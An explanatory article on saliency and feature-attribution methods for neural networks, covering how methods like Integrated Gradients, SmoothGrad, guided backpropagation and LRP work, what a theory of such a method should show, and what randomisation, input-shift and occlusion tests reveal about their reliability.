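# Theoretical justification for interpretability methods: what a formal account of an explanation method must show to be trusted

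## What is a saliency method, and why would it need a theory?

A saliency method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and scores each feature of that input for its part in the model's output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Together, the scores form an attribution. For images, people usually display the attribution as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map (also a "sensitivity map" or "pixel attribution map").

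Saliency methods are meant to show why a model gave the output it did. A doctor whose software detects a disease in a scan may want to know which part of the scan led to that result. An engineer may want to know whether an animal classifier relies on the animal or on the grass behind it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented some of the first saliency maps for a large image network, and dozens of other methods have followed. They all produce something that looks like an explanation, but it is harder to establish whether it is one.

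### The model and its gradient

Most of this literature concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a raw score for each class. The score for class $c$, $f_c(x)$, is called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $P_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. Saliency methods mostly work on the logit, because the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for that reason when they generated pictures typical of a class.

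A neural network computes $f$ in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, most often the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights. Convolutional networks, which these studies usually use for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. Each layer therefore produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, that show where in the image some pattern occurs.

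The gradient of $f_c$ with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, each of which measures how fast the logit changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a signal from the logit back through the layers, multiplying it by the weights along the way. At each ReLU, the chain rule multiplies the signal by one if the ReLU's input on the forward pass was positive, and by zero otherwise. Several saliency methods change only this ReLU step.

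### The methods

The simplest attribution is the **gradient**. In a linear model $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of $w_i$ measures how much feature $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

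**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, giving $x_i \, \partial f_c / \partial x_i$. In a linear model without a bias term, these products add up exactly to the class score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If black is 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network depends on it.

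Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. **SmoothGrad**, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range generally gave good pictures, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference.

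**Integrated Gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, commonly a black image. The method adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

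The scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property with the name completeness.

**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Begin with every feature absent, bring the features in one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The average of that change over all orders is the Shapley value of $i$:

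$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Exact calculation takes $2^d$ values of $v$. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate the result or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model to get it faster. Someone also has to decide what "absent" means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), the options include a fixed reference value, random draws from the data, and draws that fit the features still present, and these can give different attributions for the same prediction.

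**LIME** makes many altered copies of the input with some features removed, weights each copy by its similarity to the original, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one with few terms, to the outputs of $f$ on those copies. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. **Occlusion**, a cruder method, replaces a patch of the image with a neutral value and records the drop, $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\text{patch removed}})$. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs. In one photograph, covering a dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball", an object also in the picture.

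**Grad-CAM** takes gradients back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. It averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per map, then computes $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map is enlarged to the size of the image and is coarser than those from other methods.

The remaining methods belong to the group known as modified backpropagation. They send a signal backwards through the network by rules that differ from those of the true gradient. **DeconvNet**, also from Zeiler and Fergus, ignores the forward pass at a ReLU and lets the backward signal through wherever the signal itself is positive. **Guided backpropagation**, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposes both conditions at once. Three invented cases are enough to tell the rules apart:

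| Number entering the ReLU (forward) | Signal arriving (backward) | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither modified rule computes a true gradient. Both rules were meant to help visualize what activates a chosen unit in a network. They don't guarantee that the resulting images also show the reasons for a classification.

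**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with a quantity of "relevance" at the output, equal to the logit, and shares it out backwards layer by layer. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the basic rule gives it relevance in proportion:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

The **z+ rule** keeps only the positive contributions in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a unit with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2. The basic rule assigns its inputs 3, 1 and −2, while the z+ rule assigns them 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Both sets sum to 2, but the second no longer shows that one input contributed negatively. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that the motive for the z+ rule is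 that it produces very clear maps, whereas the basic rule still produces noisy ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, a related method, uses the same rule in its hidden layers.

### One function, two correct answers

Sundararajan and colleagues offer a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function $f(x)$ equals $x$ when $x < 1$ and 1 when $x \geq 1$. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, so the output goes from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(2) = 1$.

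The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 because the function is flat there. Gradient times input is therefore 2 × 0 = 0, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from 0 to 2 and multiplies the result by the distance. The derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1. Occlusion that resets $x$ to 0 gives $f(2) - f(0)$, which is also 1.

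So the only feature in the model can have an attribution of 0 or 1, and both values are correct, but for different questions. Suppose $x$ is an applicant's income and $f$ is a credit score that stops rising above some threshold. The attribution is 0 if we ask whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score, and 1 if we ask how much the applicant's income raised the score compared with having no income. Sundararajan and colleagues count the 0 against the gradient because they require a non-zero attribution for any feature whose change from the baseline alters the output. That requirement already assumes that the comparison with the baseline is the one of interest.

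The answer of 1 depends on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, Integrated Gradients also returns 0, because $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ are equal. SmoothGrad similarly depends on its noise setting. With a standard deviation of 0.2, practically none of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is nonzero, so the average gradient is close to 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16 per cent of them do, and the average is about 0.16.

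With two features, the choice of baseline can move credit from one to the other even though the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, since only the second differs from its baseline value.

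A software library can compute a saliency method's formula exactly, but this does not justify the method, because the formula may not measure what the user wants to know.

### Methods, tests and theories

Debates about saliency maps often conflate three things. A method is a procedure for producing a map. Guided backpropagation, for example, consists only of applying the rule in the last column of the table above at every ReLU. A test applies the method to particular models and measures some aspect of the result. An occlusion test covers the features that a map scores highest and measures how much the model's output changes. A randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed.

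A theory of a method derives what the method computes, or how it will behave, from stated assumptions. SmoothGrad has a small and tidy one. Let $\tilde f_\sigma(x)$ be the average of $f(x + \varepsilon)$ over Gaussian noise, in effect a blurred copy of the model. Sarpong and Commey show that, under mild conditions on $f$, the average of the gradients is exactly the gradient of the blurred copy:

$$\nabla \tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\bigr].$$

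The equation shows that a SmoothGrad map describes a blurred copy of the model rather than the model itself. No number of attractive maps could have established this. The equation fails if one takes absolute values before averaging. It also leaves open whether anyone should care about the blurred copy. A sound theory can leave this question of justification unanswered or answer it unfavourably.

Most scientific instruments can be tested against known values, as when a thermometer is calibrated against known temperatures. We cannot simply test saliency methods and keep the ones that do well, because for a large network we have no known attributions to check them against. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example of the problem. A standard image network labels a photograph of a dog guarding a book as "greyhound", with a probability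 of 35 per cent. The gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed here, or the network may really have used the book, and we cannot tell which from the maps.

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth, and they judged SmoothGrad largely by whether the highlights fell on the object. But a map that looks right is only weak evidence that it reflects what the network is doing. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the network or its training data.

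Numerical tests can also be hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to theory because they could find no empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the method. If scrambling the highest-scoring pixels lowers the logit, the pixels may have mattered, or the scrambled image may be unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object, but an accurate map will score badly if the network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf under it.

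Randomisation tests avoid part of this problem, but they can only rule a method out. If a map stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Even if the map changes, it may still be wrong in some other way.

Researchers can also design a task so that the correct explanation is known in advance, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) does for image models. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the saliency method ranks that word near the top. This is probably the best evidence a test can give, but it only concerns a cue that was deliberately planted. Applying the result to a network trained on ordinary data requires assuming that the method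 behaves the same way there, and that assumption needs an argument about how the method works.

Without a theory, it can stay unclear for years whether the speckle in a gradient map comes from the model or the method. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues wrote that the noise might accurately show scattered pixels the network uses, or might come from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the derivative. They favoured the second explanation, called it a conjecture, and asked for theoretical arguments for or against it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied their smoothing method, SmoothGrad, to a new kind of map and still described the source of the noise as uncertain, so SmoothGrad may be removing part of the explanation.

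## What should a theory of an explanation method show?

Several theories of saliency methods exist, and some come with proofs. A proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It does not guarantee that the assumptions hold for a real network, or that the conclusion tells anyone what a map means. Researchers have therefore asked for more than valid mathematics, and their demands come to roughly six:

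1. The theory accounts for several observed behaviours at once.
2. It predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet, and the prediction could fail.
3. It guides people in using the method.
4. Researchers can check its assumptions on real networks.
5. It names the question about the model that the method's output answers.
6. It connects that answer to a use, with evidence that the output serves the use.

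The first three items come from Zheng and colleagues, who used them to judge earlier theories of modified backpropagation. Items 1 to 4 measure the quality of a theory. Items 5 and 6 concern whether the method deserves trust, and a method can fail them even if its theory is excellent.

### Covering several behaviours

Zheng and colleagues objected that each earlier theory covered too little. One explained guided backpropagation but not LRP, and another did the reverse. The two methods produce similar maps and behave similarly, which would be a coincidence if each needed its own theory.

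The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a statement that merely joins separate claims an arbitrary conjunction. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) is "the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number". Evidence for one half does not support the other. A collection of theories that each cover one method has the same weakness, because an experiment on guided backpropagation provides no evidence about LRP. If a single mechanism drives both methods, a result on one is also evidence about the other.

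But a theory can also cover a lot of ground by being vague.

### Why a new prediction counts for more

In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child but easily explained the case by feelings of inferiority. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. Feelings of inferiority could explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it (he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime) and why another man dies trying to save the child (he needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue).

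Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction of this kind.

People who judge saliency methods by their pictures can easily repeat Adler's mistake. With the earlier photograph of the dog and the book, they would credit the method with finding the right evidence if the map highlighted the dog, and with exposing a network that relies on the wrong evidence if it highlighted the book.

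Popper's rule is too strict as it stands, though, and philosophers were arguing about the issue well before him. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes held that the timing adds nothing. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and he thought that reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis. Data can also clearly support a hypothesis built from them. If we draw many tickets from an urn and use the share of black ones to estimate the share in the urn, the draws are good evidence for the estimate.

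The best case for prediction is probably a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last flip. Let $R$ be the claim that this person has a reliable method of prediction. The alternative is 99 lucky guesses, so we should believe $R$ as long as

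$$P(R) \gg \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{99}\bigl(1 - P(R)\bigr).$$

The factor $(1/2)^{99}$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$, so even a very small initial probability of $R$ is enough. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. In this version the two people seem about equally believable, since anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that prediction matters mainly as a sign that the theory describes a real pattern and does not just list the data.

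Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger of fitting known data is overfitting, which means following the data so closely that the theory also fits their random errors. They consider fitting known data a fault only when the theorist fails to guard against this. The dispute continues, and Dellsén (2025) defends a merit of fitting known data in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*.

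John Worrall's version is the easiest to apply to saliency methods. Worrall asks whether the theorist needed a fact to build the theory, regardless of when the fact was discovered. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. If a physicist calculates it from a pattern of light and dark fringes, those fringes support the theory with that wavelength added only if there is other evidence that light is a wave.

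Suppose a theorist knows that certain saliency maps survive the randomisation of a network's weights, and picks an assumption about random weights because it yields that result. The result gives the assumption little support. If the assumption also implies how the maps will respond to a different change to the weights, an experiment can test it properly. A result from 2018 can still be good evidence for a theory from 2025 if it follows from the theory's central idea without special adjustment.

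In interpretability, anyone with a trained network can run a new experiment in hours, whereas astronomers had to wait for an eclipse. Papers usually present a prediction together with its confirmation, so readers can't tell how many other experiments the researchers tried first. A prediction supports a theory more strongly when another group confirms it later.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

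The claims that people base on an explanation method should be falsifiable, as should the theory behind it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call for falsifiable claims in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that an evocative picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Researchers too often assume, without checking, that the method reflects meaningful properties of the model and that the examples shown are representative.

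They show how to improve a claim in stages, using neurons that respond to one particular feature:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is not testable, because "foundation" could mean almost anything.
- "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, since such neurons might exist without doing anything important.
- "If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy" names a cause and an experiment.
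- Their strongest version adds amounts and a rival. Disabling neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network instead spreads the feature over many neurons, removing that shared pattern of activity should hurt more.

Claims about saliency maps can go through the same stages. No result could contradict the claim "The map shows what the network looks at." A test could contradict "Covering the highlighted pixels will lower the logit," but that claim would also hold for many poor maps, because covering almost any part of the object may lower the logit. A stronger claim is that the drop will be proportional to the map's scores and larger than the drop from covering the pixels an edge detector marks.

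Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, go further and deny that an attribution is an explanation. In their framework, an explanation is a hypothesis about what some part of a model does, plus evidence that the hypothesis is true. One of their examples is the hypothesis that part of a medical model creates a U-shaped risk curve with its minimum at age 50. If that part computes $f(\text{age}) = \beta_1(\text{age} - 50)^2 + \beta_0$ with $\beta_1 > 0$, the evidence is that the derivative $2\beta_1(\text{age} - 50)$ is zero at 50 and the second derivative is positive. A score of 0.3 for "age" is not a hypothesis about what the model does. It could serve as evidence for one, but someone has to state the hypothesis first.

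### Guidance and checkable assumptions

Zheng and colleagues complained that earlier theories explained why certain maps behave oddly but didn't help users do anything about it. Even a small theory can give users practical guidance. In the theory of SmoothGrad, the amount of noise determines how much the model is blurred. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to slight changes should therefore use little noise, even if more noise gives a prettier map.

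Most theories of deep networks make simplifying assumptions, so a theory of an explanation method should show whether those simplifications matter. Zheng and colleagues tested the assumptions of one of their theorems, which requires the weight vectors of any two neurons in a layer to be at right angles and have the same length. They measured angles and lengths in VGG16, a standard image network. The network came close to meeting both conditions with random weights but met them less well with trained weights. They think this partly explains why the effect they predict is weaker in the trained network. The poorer fit matters because people want explanations of trained networks.

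### An excellent theory of a useless method

Consider an invented saliency method that scores each pixel by how much its brightness differs from that of its right-hand neighbour:

$$R_i = |x_i - x_{i+1}|.$$

The theory of this method is that the map depends only on the image. This explains why the outlines are sharp and follow objects, and why randomising the network's weights doesn't change the map. It predicts that the maps for "dog" and "cat" will be identical for the same image, and that an evenly coloured region will score zero even if the network classifies by colour alone. It also gives clear guidance, which is never to use the method to explain a network. The theory meets every criterion that Zheng and colleagues proposed, even though it shows that the method should not be trusted.

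According to Zheng and colleagues, Weili Nie and colleagues proposed a theory in 2018 in which guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. This would undermine reading the resulting map as a list of reasons for the network's output. Zheng and colleagues conclude from their own theory that modified backpropagation shows the input information a network uses and does not score the importance of pixels. They present this as support for the methods, but it supports a different use from the one most people had in mind.

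### Naming the question

The invented method fails because nobody wanted to know about differences in brightness. To see a failure like this in a real method, we need to know what the user wanted to know. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of statements defining this the field's fundamental limitation. Developers often define a method only by its algorithm, which makes the argument circular, because importance is then whatever the algorithm returns and the algorithm can't be wrong. Haufe and colleagues give LIME as an example, because its developers never defined which features it should highlight.

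Different people also want to know different things about a model. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring decision. A doctor may want to know whether a clinical model relies on features without biological relevance. A developer may only want to know which features the model uses, so that they can delete the rest. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. A non-zero score for sex would help the developer, but it would not answer the regulator's question, because a model can use a feature merely to cancel noise in another one.

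Stating a question formally makes it possible to prove whether it can be answered. Haufe and colleagues point to work by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, the problem of finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Karimi and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem over a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe which variables influence which others. This allowed them to show that solving the problem in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, and that observational data alone cannot provide this knowledge. They therefore turned to methods that work with partial knowledge.

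No theorem can show that a formal question is the one the user meant to ask. Haufe and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers work out the definitions with the people who will use the explanations.

### From a definition to a use

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) treat the stated question as the first of several linked steps. They say researchers need a definition of what they are explaining and to whom, properties that the explanation must have, evaluations that test for those properties, and an application in which somebody acts on the result. They object that researchers usually work on these separately.

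Nearly everyone agrees that an explanation should be faithful to the model, but researchers test this in different ways, for example by randomising weights, altering the input or retraining the model. A method can pass one test and fail another, and without a definition of faithfulness nobody can say which result matters. Faithfulness may also not be enough. A map could correctly highlight a lesion in a mammogram that the radiologist had already found, but give no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

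Moshkovitz and colleagues call some metrics mathematically precise but practically meaningless, because nobody has checked whether better scores help people with any practical task. They propose treating a metric's usefulness as a hypothesis to be tested. If stable explanations are supposed to help people find faults in a model, researchers should first show that people find more faults when explanations are more stable.

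### What researchers and users do now

Moshkovitz and colleagues carried out two surveys to find out how far current practice is from this. For the first, they collected explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They searched abstracts for keywords and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove irrelevant papers, which left 617. They then used the same model to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each paper.

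| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% |
| A main focus on mathematical theory | 20% |
| A formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| A study with human users | 11% |

When Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely at the theoretical papers, they found that the theory typically dealt with side issues.

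These figures are rough. The researchers checked only 25 randomly chosen answers from the language model and agreed with 22. An error rate of around 12 per cent matters little for the 77 per cent figure, but it is as large as the 11 per cent figure for formal definitions, which also varied from 7 to 16 per cent between conferences. The questions concerned what papers claim, so the survey would count a worthless definition and might miss an unannounced one. Only 18 per cent of the papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, so the survey describes explainability research in general. A similar check of 187 papers from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference in 2025 found even fewer formal definitions, 0 and 4 per cent respectively.

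The second survey asked people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of 43 respondents, 9 had used only models simple enough to read directly, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left them out of the main results. The remaining 34 could give several reasons for choosing their method. Eighteen chose it because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 (29.4 per cent) because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness at all, and 5 of those 8 assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped moderately or significantly.

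With 34 respondents, 29 per cent could easily be 17 or 46 per cent in the wider population, even if the sample were random. The sample wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who like explanation methods may have been more willing to answer. About 70 per cent of the 34 worked in academia, so the survey gives little evidence about industry. Still, academics probably care at least as much about rigorous backing as other users do.

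### Should the foundations come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put foundations ahead of new methods. They don't call for a pause, and they exempt research that studies the inner workings of networks only for scientific understanding. They also raise three objections and reply to them.

One objection is that the field is too young for this kind of theory. Many current methods are broken, and proving theorems about them may waste effort that could go into developing better ones. One reply is that foundations also include clear goals and evaluations for methods that don't exist yet. That is fair, but theorems about current methods may still be worth proving, because they may show which methods are broken.

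Another objection is that new methods bring quick, practical benefits, while foundations may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that good principles would bring larger and more lasting gains and keep people out of dead ends. This is a prediction, and their own survey gives the objection some support, since most users said the methods had helped. But they caution that in earlier research, practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

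The most serious objection is that deep learning methods worked before there was theory to explain them, and explanation methods might develop the same way. The theory of deep learning is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanation methods are unlikely to follow this path, because deep learning researchers could measure progress by counting a classifier's mistakes on a shared benchmark, and explanation methods have no such measure. The history of saliency maps supports their view. Guided backpropagation appeared in 2014, but researchers did not report until 2018 that its maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, whereas a classifier that ignored its training would have failed its first test.

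In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the project, team member Srinivas (2026) admits that the team's own papers don't necessarily meet all its criteria. Srinivas advises researchers to consider deleting any claim that isn't easily falsifiable, and hopes the field will one day have a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark used to measure progress in computer vision. ImageNet scored models against correct labels, so an equivalent for explanations would first need agreement on what a correct explanation is.

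## What do saliency maps do that a theory must account for?

A good theory of saliency methods has to explain how they behave in experiments. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used image networks, and some of their results conflict.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps of the same images from copies with random weights. In the main version of the test, they randomised the weights one block at a time, from the layer that produces the logits down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a standard network for photographs. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained.

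They compared the maps using several measures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance, and they calculated it both on the signed scores and on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

The label test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

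| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, but the signs are scrambled | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still highlights most of the object |

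Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and then to the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

These two methods also produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output. The maps still looked much the same when Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by its detected edges, which removes everything else.

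Guided backpropagation maps also barely change when the user asks about another class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" looks much like the map for "cat". Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found that some backpropagation methods hardly distinguish one neuron from another. Each class score is the output of one neuron, so a method with this fault cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

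### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the input and adjusted the network to compensate. They added a constant $m$ to every image and corrected the bias of each neuron in the first layer:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m.$$

The correction cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every picture, so one might expect the same explanations.

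Gradient times input can change with the pixel encoding even when the model's output does not. Suppose a model takes one pixel as input and computes $f_1(x) = 3x$, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A pixel of 0.8 gives an output of 2.4. Subtracting 1 from every pixel value makes black −1 and white 0. The same pixel becomes −0.2, and the model adjusted for this shift, $f_2(x) = 3x + 3$, still gives 2.4. The gradient is 3 in both cases, but gradient times input falls from 2.4 to −0.6. For a black pixel it falls from 0 to −3, so an empty black background now seems to matter.

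Kindermans and colleagues did this with a network that reads handwritten digits. The maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed. Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline was unaffected, because the value for black shifts along with the image. However, when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, the checkerboard appeared in the map even with this baseline. They also worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat to find a shift that would put the cat into an explanation of a digit.

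For Integrated Gradients, this is arguably the user's mistake. After the shift, zero means white, so a zero baseline compares the image with a white picture instead of a black one. Gradient times input is harder to defend because it treats zero as special without letting the user choose a baseline. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the failure as the input-side counterpart of its own test, which changes a network's weights without changing its function.

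Guided backpropagation did worst on the weight test but passed this one, in which every pixel shifts by the same amount. Passing is only weak evidence for the method, because an edge detector would pass too.

### Occlusion tests rank the methods differently

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran both randomisation and occlusion tests on three image networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 image patches with the highest average scores in each map, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less unnatural than one with grey squares.

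Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test. A theory has to explain how a map can depend so little on the trained weights and still highlight patches that matter to the trained network.

Binder and colleagues think that part of the answer lies in how the randomisation test measures similarity. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, SSIM is the product $L \times S$ of two factors. The first compares the average values $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ of the patches, and the second compares their patterns:

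$$L = \frac{2\bar A \bar B + k_1}{\bar A^2 + \bar B^2 + k_1}, \qquad S = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + k_2}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k_2}.$$

Here var is the variance of a patch, cov is the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. A low SSIM counts as a pass because it means that the map changed. Binder and colleagues proved that, for fixed means and variances and a covariance that is not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. This minimum is at most

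$$\frac{k_2}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k_2}.$$

Suppose both patches have the same mean, each has a variance of 0.05, and $k_2$ is 0.001. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and SSIM is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. If they are smooth and share some structure, with a covariance of 0.03, SSIM is 0.061/0.101, or about 0.60. A random-number generator would therefore pass the test almost perfectly, although its maps explain nothing.

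To check that a high SSIM score meant something, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise and got an average score of 0.00027. This result also shows how easily noise gets a low score. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for Spearman's correlation and mean squared error, so replacing SSIM with either measure does not avoid the problem. They add that the gradients of ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which would help gradient maps pass the randomization test.

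The objection weakens the evidence for the gradient, which passed the test, much more than the evidence against guided backpropagation, which failed it. Noise can make a useless method look sensitive to the weights, but it can't make a sensitive method produce nearly identical maps before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, but object to using it to rank methods. They also argue that even a faithful map should stay partly the same, because randomising the upper layers leaves strong activations in the lower layers intact.

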